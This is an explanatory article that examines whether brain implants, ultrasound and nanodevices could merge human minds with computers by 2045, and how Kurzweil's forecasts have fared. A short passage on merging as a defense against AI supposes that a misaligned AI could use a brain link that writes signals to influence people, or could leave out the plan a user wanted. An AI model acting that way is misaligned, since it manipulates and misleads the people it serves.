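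Neurograins, from Brown University, are small chips with their own amplifiers and radio transmitters. They can send about a million bits a second to a receiver, but they use more power than neural dust. The injectable mesh is so flexible that it caused no lasting scars in the brain for at least a year, which makes it a promising replacement for stiff electrodes. It still has to be injected through the skull with a needle and connected to the outside by a wire.

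Magnetoelectric particles are the only devices in the table smaller than a synaptobot. They turn a magnetic field from outside the head into a local electric field, and researchers can use magnets to pull them from the blood into the brain. But they have no computer and no individual addresses. The magnetic field affects all the particles in an area at once, so researchers can't use it to target a single neuron.

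The immune-cell experiment comes closest to Kurzweil's idea. Marblestone and colleagues suggested in 2013 that immune cells might carry microchips into the brain, since some can cross the blood-brain barrier. In 2025, Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT reported doing this in mice. They attached tiny electronic devices to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and injected them into a vein. The cells traveled to an inflamed part of the brain, as they naturally do, and the devices stimulated neurons there when they received near-infrared light from outside.

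This shows that electronics can enter the brain through the blood without surgery by using cells that can already cross the barrier. But inflammation guided the cells, and a healthy brain has no such signal at each of its 86 billion neurons. The devices also didn't record anything or send data out.

Even smaller sensors for reading signals are at an earlier stage. Freethink's *Researchers have created a brain sensor swarm* describes NeuroSWARM3, particles about the size of a virus that would turn a neuron's electrical signals into changes in light, which a detector outside the skull would read. When BBC Science Focus interviewed one of its developers for *The injectable nanosensor that will one day read your thoughts*, the team had not yet begun experiments in animals.

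### Merge Labs: molecules and ultrasound

The best-funded attempt to avoid electrodes in the brain is Merge Labs, an American company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It has raised $252 million from Altman, OpenAI and others, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). In January 2026 the company said on its website that it would connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and use ultrasound to carry information, according to TASS's *Финансируемая OpenAI компания хочет «объединить» мозг и компьютер без чипа*. OpenAI said this would speed up communication between people and computers, partly through AI that adapts to the user.

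The ultrasound half of the plan builds on existing research. When neurons in an area become more active, more blood flows to them, and the moving blood cells change the ultrasound echo. Zhang (2026) reports in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* that the method can distinguish points about 0.1 millimeters apart, which is far finer than scalp electrodes can. A cube 0.1 millimeters wide would hold about 16 neurons at the density of the human brain sample mapped after epilepsy surgery.

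But blood flow takes one to two seconds to respond, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. A faster scanner wouldn't remove this delay, because it occurs in the blood vessels. Ultrasound can therefore show which small areas are active, but can't follow the spikes of individual neurons. This may be enough to detect a mood or an intention, but it is much too slow to decode speech at a normal pace.

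The molecules might make up for this if they respond to neurons directly. Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech scientist and one of Merge's founders, is known for his work on gas-filled protein shells that show up on ultrasound. Cells can make these shells if researchers give them the right genes. Molecules that changed their echo whenever a neuron fired would be a kind of biological neural dust, with no chip to power. They would also fit Jones's view that nanotechnology in the body should work more like biology than like machinery. But if the neurons have to make the molecules, a virus or some other carrier must deliver the genes to each neuron. Gene delivery is also the main obstacle to using optogenetics throughout the brain.

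Merge has not announced what products it plans to offer. Most of the results so far come from its predecessor, the nonprofit Forest Neurotech, which used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries. Focused ultrasound can also write signals, by stimulating or quieting neurons. Zhang says that systems that both read and write are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and that the long-term safety of ultrasound in the brain is unclear.

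The skull is still an obstacle. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that Merge intends to place its hardware beneath the skull or behind an opening in it, so patients would still need surgery even if nothing entered the brain tissue. The article puts solid results from Merge more than a decade away. Two other companies want to avoid surgery. Bridge Neurotech, which also grew out of Forest, is developing a wearable device. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull. The image doesn't show neurons' activity, but Aleph thinks the method could eventually record a million separate points throughout the brain, or one for every 86,000 neurons.

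## Would a faster connection amount to a merger with computers?

Even a device that exchanged signals with every neuron would not necessarily make one mind out of a person and a computer. "Merger" can mean anything from using a phone to sharing thoughts with a machine:

| Degree of merger | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | The person gives commands with the body and sees or hears the results | A phone or chatbot |
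| Controlling it by thought | An implant detects the commands, but the results still arrive through the senses | The speech implant in Card's study |
| Exchanging signals continuously | A device reads from the brain and writes to it without waiting for a command | Stimulators that detect a seizure and respond to it |
| Sharing one thinking process | Brain and computer each do part of the same thought | None |

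The speed of a connection doesn't determine how close it comes to the shared thinking Kurzweil predicts. An epilepsy stimulator exchanges signals with the brain all day, but nobody considers it part of the patient's mind. Two philosophers have argued that a paper notebook can be part of a person's mind, even though it exchanges almost no information with the brain.

### Can a notebook be part of a mind?

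Clark and Chalmers (1998) began *The extended mind* with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. They then imagined a future player with an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the game does. If the implant's work would count as thinking, it is hard to explain why the game's work doesn't, when the main difference is whether it happens inside or outside the skull.

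Their other example is about memory. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, they wrote that "it just happens that this information lies beyond the skin."

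The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim that a calculator can be part of someone's thinking. Other critics object that a tool can affect a person's thinking without being part of it, as glasses affect what someone reads.

If Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, people began merging with their tools when they learned to write, and a merger in 2045 would be nothing new. But Clark and Chalmers set conditions that most tools don't meet. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds entries easily and trusts them without checking. He also wrote each entry down because he had already accepted it as true, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require this. They expected that the internet would not meet the conditions for most users. A chatbot's answer to a new question doesn't meet them either, at least for anyone careful enough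 to check it, and sending the answer straight into the brain wouldn't change that.

### Musk's argument about slow output

Elon Musk thinks the main obstacle is that people communicate too slowly. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said people average less than one bit per second of output over a day. He said that for a computer that can send trillions of bits per second, dealing with a person is "like talking to a tree." He thought implants could raise output by a factor of a thousand to a million, and perhaps more. He said Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in five years, but its record in October 2026 was 11.32 bits per second.

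Musk's average is about right. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, which at five letters per word and one bit per letter is 80,000 bits, or 0.9 bits per second over 24 hours. But the average is low mainly because people spend most of the day asleep or silent, and a faster link wouldn't give them more to say.

His argument about compression is better. To explain a complicated idea, a speaker has to reduce it to a few syllables, and the listener has to rebuild it from them. Much gets lost. A direct link might avoid this by sending the idea itself.

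A faster connection could transmit an idea only if the idea already exists in the brain in a form that another system can use. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that this assumption misunderstands how communication works. A short sentence can convey a lot because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so the words only have to update what the listener knows. Someone who received the speaker's brain activity without that shared background might understand less than someone who heard the sentence.

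### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that the brain itself is slow, and estimates that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits settle a choice among 1,024. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard she presses it.

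An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two per second. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because the preceding text makes it easy to guess:

2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

To test whether the fingers cause the limit, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In one competition, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits per second before he began solving it.

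| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects at a glance | 30 to 50 |

So "about 10" covers a tenfold range, partly because the methods differ. The figure for speech is based only on how well each syllable predicts the next, while the figure for listening is based on the assumption that people also use the wider context, which leaves less new information in each word.

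Zheng and Meister estimated the input by multiplying the 6 million cone cells in one eye by the 270 bits per second that each can transmit. The result is about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second, more than 100 million times the rate of behavior. However, the two figures measure different things, because the input figure includes everything the cells could signal, useful or not, while the output figure counts only what affects the task.

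The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made a related objection in a published comment. They argued that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the brain's neurons, according to Xie and Alanwar's summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Sauerbrei still called the case for conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025). An earlier study, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), gave an even lower estimate for deliberate control, 3 to 4 bits per second.

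Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tried to estimate how much information movement involves. He took 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This is too high as an estimate of what the brain controls, because it treats every position as an independent choice, and an elbow can't jump to a random angle every tenth of a second. Angle's other objections are better. He points out that a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a license plate, even though the number on the plate contains little information. In the same way, an implant may need many electrodes to find the few bits that matter. He also argues that people value experiences, not just decisions, and that a spoken description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it. Angle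 runs Paradromics, which promotes implants with many electrodes, but neither point depends on that.

### What a faster link could speed up

If the limit is in the brain, a faster link can save only the time that people now spend moving. The blindfolded solver took 12.78 seconds in all, including 5.5 seconds to study the cube. An implant that then turned the cube instantly would have made him only about 2.3 times as fast, because he would still have needed those 5.5 seconds.

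People with paralysis can gain much more, because their bodies do limit how fast they can communicate. The man in Card's study went from 7 words a minute to 56, or from 0.6 to 4.7 bits per second on Zheng and Meister's measure. A healthy person who types 40 words a minute produces 3.3 bits per second. An implant might triple or quadruple that rate, but talking to the computer might do the same.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, no faster than by telephone. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because moving a cursor has limits of its own. If users with many more electrodes could make deliberate choices at 100 bits per second, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

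Jiang warns that all the existing measurements come from people using their bodies, so a faster stream of inner plans could exist unmeasured. No one knows what causes the limit, either. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for decisions, has about a billion neurons, while models can make simple decisions with a few thousand. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit. Until someone finds the cause, engineers can't tell whether an implant could remove the limit or where it would have to go.

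### Adding to the neocortex

Kurzweil's plan is meant to enlarge the brain as well as speed up its output. He describes the neocortex as about 300 million modules, each of which learns to recognize a pattern. The modules form levels, with the lowest recognizing the edges of letters and the highest recognizing ideas such as irony. He argues that our ancestors gained more levels when their neocortex grew, which made language and art possible. Nanorobots would add further levels by connecting the top of the hierarchy to similar modules in the cloud.

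The ten-bit limit is a weaker objection to this plan, because parts of the brain exchange far more information with each other than people exchange with computers. The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million axons, connects the two halves of the brain. If each axon carries one spike per second, and a spike conveys 2 bits, as Zheng and Meister estimate, the total is up to 4 × 10⁸ bits per second.

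Surgeons sometimes cut this bundle to stop severe seizures from spreading. In experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, some of these patients said they had seen nothing when a word appeared on their left, where only the right half of the brain could see it. But their left hand, which the right half controls, could pick out the object the word named. The halves had worked as one before the bundle was cut, so a good enough connection can apparently join two large thinking systems.

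Nobody knows how many axons this takes. Patients who keep only the rear part of the bundle often show few of these effects, and people born without the bundle usually don't behave like split-brain patients. Even after a complete cut, some patients can respond with either hand to things on both sides. Neuralink's original implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the bundle has about 200,000 times as many axons. If the number of electrodes keeps doubling every 5.9 years, implants will have as many electrodes as the bundle has axons in about a century, though a merger might need far fewer electrodes.

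The distance to the cloud is a smaller problem. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 1,000 kilometers away would take at least 10 milliseconds. Many signals take about that long to cross between the halves of the brain.

Learning to interpret each other's signals would be much harder for the two systems. The halves of a brain develop together from before birth, but a module in the cloud would have to learn what the activity of its neighboring neurons means in one particular person, since no two brains represent an idea with the same cells. The brain would also have to learn what the module's signals mean and when to rely on them. Even an extensively trained AI would have to go through this process, because the numbers inside it don't correspond to anyone's pattern of neural spikes.

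Brains can adapt to surprising inputs. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment in which blind people learned to see through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. In people born blind, areas that normally handle vision help process sentences. Adults who learn to read develop an area that responds to written words. The cortex can therefore take on tasks it did not evolve to do.

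The brain can't learn everything equally fast, though. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a cursor with signals from their motor cortex, then changed how neural activity moved the cursor. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new rule used patterns of activity their neurons already tended to produce. They had much more trouble if it required new patterns, and a later study found that learning these took days of gradual training. The monkeys could also see from the cursor whether they were right, but an outside module that contributed to a half-formed idea would provide no such clear feedback.

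Jiang makes a similar argument about downloading skills. A pianist's brain activity works with that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone else's brain wouldn't make them a pianist. An implant might still speed up practice. Kurzweil's plan depends more on knowledge than on skills like piano playing, and Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

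### Merging as a defense against AI

Some advocates want a merger mainly because they fear what will happen without one. In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman called it "probably our best-case scenario." He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will conflict, so people and AI should become one team. But he used the term broadly. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones and social media direct people's actions and feelings, and wrote that it might take the form of electrodes or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

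Musk has a similar worry. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared people's possible future to that of gorillas, which are confined to zoos and small patches of jungle because humans became smarter. He told Fridman that faster output would help keep AI in line with what people collectively want, though he didn't claim it was sure to. OpenAI gave a milder reason when it invested in Altman's company Merge Labs. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) said that brain interfaces would give people a more natural way to express what they want.

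The main objection is that the human half of the partnership would soon contribute very little. A single Rubin chip can do 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations in the second it takes a person to make a ten-bit choice. A machine that has to wait for approval at every step loses most of its speed, and its owners may lose to competitors who don't wait. But if the machine acts without approval, the person mostly just watches. In chess, for example, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone, but today's best programs gain little from a human partner.

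Musk answers that the slower part can still be in charge. His example is the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and desire. The cortex is much smarter, yet it spends much of its effort satisfying limbic desires. AI could be a third layer that serves both. Ten bits per second might be enough for this, because in one second a person could choose among 1,024 detailed plans that an AI had prepared. The person's control would then depend on how well they understood the plans and whether the AI had left out the one they would have wanted.

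Musk's comparison assumes that an AI would serve a person as the cortex serves the limbic system, which is what he needs to show. The cortex serves the limbic system because they evolved in the same body and neither can survive without the other. An AI has no such reason to serve a person unless its developers give it one, and connecting it to a brain doesn't provide that reason. Musk says only that the merger might happen "in a benign scenario". If the AI is already trying to do what people want, they can tell it through a keyboard. If it isn't, a link that can write signals into the brain gives it a new way to influence them.

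A faster link could still help a well-meaning AI understand its user. Musk says a phone's biggest problem is working out what its owner wants. Brain signals might show that someone has noticed a mistake before they can explain it, and many such signals could arrive without the person choosing to send each one. But Jiang distinguishes what a device can detect from what a person means to express. Someone may prepare a word and then decide not to use it, or feel an impulse they would never act on. An AI that obeyed those signals would be acting against the user's wishes. If it asked the user to confirm each one, it would again be limited by how slowly people make deliberate choices.

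### Would the result be the same person?

An implant that only adds abilities leaves the original brain in place, so it raises few new questions about identity. Those questions become difficult if the machine takes over what the brain used to do. If surgeons replaced one neuron with an artificial part that behaved in exactly the same way, almost nobody would say the patient had died. But if the surgeons gradually replaced every neuron, there would be no obvious point at which one person ended and another began.

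Copying is different because the original can survive. If a computer runs a perfect copy of someone who is still alive, the two will start to have different experiences, and it is hard to see how both could be that one person. Musk thinks information is what matters. He told Fridman that if someone were painlessly taken apart and put back together a moment later with no information lost, the destruction of the first body would be irrelevant. But the same information could also produce two people, so it isn't enough to identify the original.

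The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Mind design could you merge with artificial intelligence*, imagines a shop in 2045 that sells brain enhancements, including a chip that reveals the inner thoughts of loved ones. She asks how many a customer could buy before becoming someone else. Futurism's *Scientist* reported her warning in the Financial Times that merging with AI could be "suicide for the human mind." Her example comes from a Greg Egan story in which everyone receives a device called the jewel at birth. The jewel learns to imitate its owner's brain perfectly, and surgeons later remove the brain and let the jewel take over. Schneider doubts that the jewel could ever be the person, because the brain was still thinking while the jewel learned to copy it.

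Her argument is strongest against a device that works alongside the brain and then replaces it, and weaker against replacing neurons one at a time, because then there is never a second complete mind. Kurzweil's plan could lead to either. The cloud would at first add to a working brain, but if it came to do nearly all of the thinking, the biological part might eventually die with no noticeable change in the person's behavior, so friends and family couldn't tell from their behavior whether the person had survived.

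## How have forecasts of a merger by 2045 fared?

Kurzweil has been making predictions with specific dates since the 1980s, and enough of those dates have passed to check his record. His predictions about software have done well. The devices he predicted for use on or inside the body, which the merger depends on, have mostly arrived late or not at all.

| Published | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
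|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Phones translate speech | 2009 | Correct |
| 1999 | Cars drive themselves | 2009 | Late; driverless taxis now run in several cities |
| 1999 | Neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use | 2019 | Right about neural networks only |
| 1999 | Chips made of carbon nanotubes are common | 2019 | Wrong; chips still use silicon |
| 1999 | Convincing artificial touch for the whole body is widely available | 2019 | Wrong |
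| 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Short versions passed; a stricter one still open |
| 1999 | Implants improve memory and reasoning | 2029 | Open; today's implants treat illness and disability |
| 2005 | Full-immersion virtual reality for sight and hearing | 2010 | Late; the best headsets now come close |
| 2005 | Scientists have effective models of all brain regions | Mid-2020s | Missed |
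| 2005 | Nanorobots create virtual reality from inside the nervous system | About 2030 | Open; no such robot exists |
| 2024 | Brain interfaces affect daily life much as smartphones do | About 2034 | Open; only dozens of people have long-term implants |
| 2024 | The neocortex connects to the cloud | 2030s | Open; no device can do this |
| 2024 | People extend their minds many millions-fold | 2045 | Open |

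Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test has fared best so far. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has much harder rules. Kurzweil notes that a program would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because nobody would mistake a machine for a person if it solved any math problem instantly.

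He also writes that passing the test will bring humanity to the "Fifth Epoch", his name for the period when brains and computers merge. However, a program can pass the test without any link to a brain.

Kurzweil's latest project shows that work on connecting brains to computers is still at an early stage. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

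Other forecasts are much vaguer. In his 2017 essay on the merger, Sam Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075. That range also covered guesses about when AI or genetically enhanced people would surpass ordinary humans. Altman thought the merger had already begun with phones, so it's hard to see what would prove such a forecast wrong.

### Scoring the predictions

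In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent, a figure he repeated in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he named self-driving cars as a miss. In an earlier count, cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 94 percent of only 108 predictions entirely or essentially correct.

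Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI forecasts, asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided them into 172 statements, which nine people rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers gave harsher ratings. Kurzweil's book later became one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

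| Judges | Predictions for | Number | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The biggest reason for the gap is that Kurzweil interprets his own predictions generously. He counted iPods carried in shirt pockets or worn as pins as fulfilling his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He rated his prediction of full-immersion virtual reality by 2010 as essentially correct because the computer game industry was "rapidly moving in this direction". His evidence was 3D television and Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for controlling games, but neither provides full immersion. By that standard,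 using a good headset and a chatbot in 2045 could count as a merger.

He also allows a few years' delay, because the book gave its predictions by decade. That seems fair for long-range forecasts, and a merger in 2048 would still be a remarkable success. Some of his critics got their facts wrong. For example, they called his prediction of a translating telephone false, but translation apps were on sale by the end of 2009. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers might not have known about new products either.

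The score also depends on how the judges divide the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. The second part took no foresight, but it counted as much as the first.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own record. Even 30 percent accuracy is much better than chance for predictions this specific. In 2020, one reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but is much better at predicting software.

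### What accelerates, and what doesn't

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil bases his dates on the idea that two kinds of feedback speed up progress. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and success attracts more money. Any method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new one to take over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so that growth continues.

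In the 2001 essay he estimated that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade. The total progress over T years, measured in years at the pace of 2000, would then be

(10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

For a century, this comes to about 14,800 years of progress. Kurzweil said 20,000, apparently because he applied each decade's final pace to the whole decade. Neither number can be tested, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in general.

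The growth in computing power only partly supports Kurzweil. He wrote in 2001 that the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled every three years early in the 20th century, then every two years, and was now doubling every year. He expected the doublings to keep getting faster. But the 11,200-fold gain reported in his 2024 book is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months. Annual doubling would have produced about a 260,000-fold gain. Growth has been exponential, but it has slowed since 2001.

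He has a second good example in DNA sequencing. The cost of sequencing a person's genome fell by about 99.997 percent between his two books, which means it halved roughly every 14 months. Progress on connecting to brains has been much slower:

| Measure | Change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 11,200 times more since 2005 | 16 months |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | 33,000 times less since 2005 | 14 months |
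| Cost of mapping one neuron's connections | $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 recently | About 5 years |
| Electrodes in a human implant | 96 in 2004 to 1,024 in 2024 | 5.9 years |
| Neurons recorded at once in animals | Five decades of experiments | 7.4 years |

At this rate, the cost of mapping a neuron would not fall to 12 cents until the 2070s. A human connectome would then cost $10 billion. Automatic tracing could make this happen much sooner.

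In his 2010 review, Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. If that had continued, a scanner that could distinguish cubes 3 millimeters wide in 2010 would now distinguish cubes about 46 nanometers wide, smaller than a synapse. In 2024, the Digital Twin Brain still used scans with 3-millimeter cubes. Electron microscopes can image synapses, but only in slices of dead tissue.

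Cheaper data hasn't accelerated medicine as he expected either. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he now expects this by 2030. Life expectancy in the United States rose by only about two years between 2001 and 2024.

Kurzweil limits his claim of exponential improvement to information technologies, which he argues keep improving because storing or sending a bit takes almost no material or energy. When critics asked why razors hadn't gone from four blades to eight, he answered that shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology. An electrode, however, has to displace tissue and give off heat inside a living person. If Kurzweil can decide afterward that a slow technology was never an information technology, nothing could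 prove his claim wrong.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) had already made a related complaint in *The Singularity Is Far*, writing that Kurzweil sees exponential trends like Moore's law everywhere he looks, including in brain imaging. In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean applied the objection to Kurzweil's newer forecasts for farming and medicine. He wrote that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes", because plants take time to grow no matter how quickly farmers exchange information.

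### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known argument against the 2045 date in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, engineers must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought that none of these would happen by 2045.

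Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow the first route. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge and complicated theories they need to make progress. For example, Allen and Greaves pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate how it flies. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* described their article as cautionary.

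Kurzweil replied within days. In the opening of his reply, reprinted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written to answer such objections. His main argument was that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the part of the genome describing the brain compresses to about 25 million bytes, and concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times.

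In another reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that engineers could scan a brain and simulate it without understanding how it works.

Allen and Greaves turned out to be wrong about AI. Engineers created powerful software by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain or a scan of one. Such software helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Kurzweil was much closer on the date, but he had expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain.

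The complexity brake describes brain research much better. Scientists still can't reproduce the full behavior of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they have had a map of its wiring for 40 years. Kurzweil's argument about the genome doesn't help much here, because a genome describes how to grow a brain, while an implant has to work with a particular adult brain. The synaptic weights of an adult brain would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, at least four million times as much information as Kurzweil found in the genome.

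Training could also get around the brake for some interfaces. The speech decoder in Card's study learned from examples, so nobody needed a theory of how the brain produces speech. But researchers have few such examples for ideas and memories.

### Could AI speed up the work?

The best argument today for a merger by 2045 is that AI will soon do much of the research. The slow trends in electrodes and brain mapping come from work that people did mostly without such help. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and working a thousand times as fast. He wrote that a year would be like a millennium for them. AI systems that invent new materials, design electrodes and decode brain signals could make the old trends irrelevant.

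Forecasters disagree about when AI will match human abilities. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI", his term for a system that can do the ordinary mental tasks people can do, at over 50 percent before 2028. Two days later, in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself quickly enough to surpass any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. These forecasts are for different things, but Legg's date would leave AI about 17 years to work on a merger by 2045, while Erdil's median would leave five.

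Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking:

total time = waiting time + thinking time ÷ speedup

Suppose an implant takes 20 years to develop, and researchers spend eight of them on design and analysis and 12 waiting for results from animals and patients and for regulators' decisions. If AI did the design and analysis a million times faster, the project would still take 12 years.

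AI could also shorten the wait. Better designs would mean fewer failed trials, and companies could test many designs at once. Kurzweil expects AI simulations to transform drug trials, according to a Cato Institute review of the 2024 book. Kean objects that a drug that looks good on a computer still has to be tested in living creatures. A simulation of a brain implant would have to predict harm to a human brain over many years, and researchers would need years of data from real patients before they could trust it.

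Some of the waiting comes from statistics. To show with 95 percent confidence that an implant causes fewer than one serious problem per 1,000 years of use, a company needs about 3,000 years of use without any. It could follow 3,000 people for one year or 300 for ten. The larger trial is quicker but can't detect harm that takes a decade to appear. The Dutch woman with ALS lost control of her implant after seven and a half years, which a one-year trial would have missed no matter how many people took part.

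### Counting back from 2045

Earlier devices give a rough idea of how long it takes to get from the first patient to approval:

| Device | First human use | Approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 1961 | 1984, United States | 23 |
| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | 1987 | 1997, United States | 10 |
| Epilepsy stimulator that responds to seizures | 2004 | 2013, United States | 9 |
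| PRIMA retinal implant | 2017 | 2026, Europe | 9 |

Some devices have progressed faster. The main trial of the Argus II retinal implant began in 2007, and the FDA approved the implant in 2013. Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024 and is now about to start its pivotal trial.

For large numbers of people to merge with computers by 2045, a device would have to pass through several stages. The schedule below uses nine years for trials in patients. The other durations are rough assumptions, and the faster schedule assumes that AI and cooperative regulators cut the total nearly in half.

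| Stage | Usual length | Must start by | Faster length | Must start by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many healthy people get the device | 5 years | 2040 | 2 years | 2043 |
| Long-term trials in healthy volunteers | 6 years | 2034 | 4 years | 2039 |
| Trials in patients, up to approval | 9 years | 2025 | 5 years | 2034 |
| Animal studies | 4 years | 2021 | 2 years | 2032 |

On the usual schedule, animal studies should have started in 2021 with a device that could connect much of the neocortex to a computer. No such device exists yet. On the faster schedule, engineers have until 2032 to build one, and the first version has to work. Powerful AI would have about four years to help them if Legg is right, but Erdil expects full automation to take until 2040, which would be too late for this schedule.

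These stages could overlap. Doctors might begin trials in healthy people before the device was approved for patients, or a country with looser rules might allow those trials sooner. Regulators can also move fast in an emergency. They authorized the first Covid vaccines less than a year after the virus's genome was published, partly because companies ran stages in parallel that they would normally run in sequence. But those vaccines built on decades of earlier research, and their makers could measure the benefit within months.

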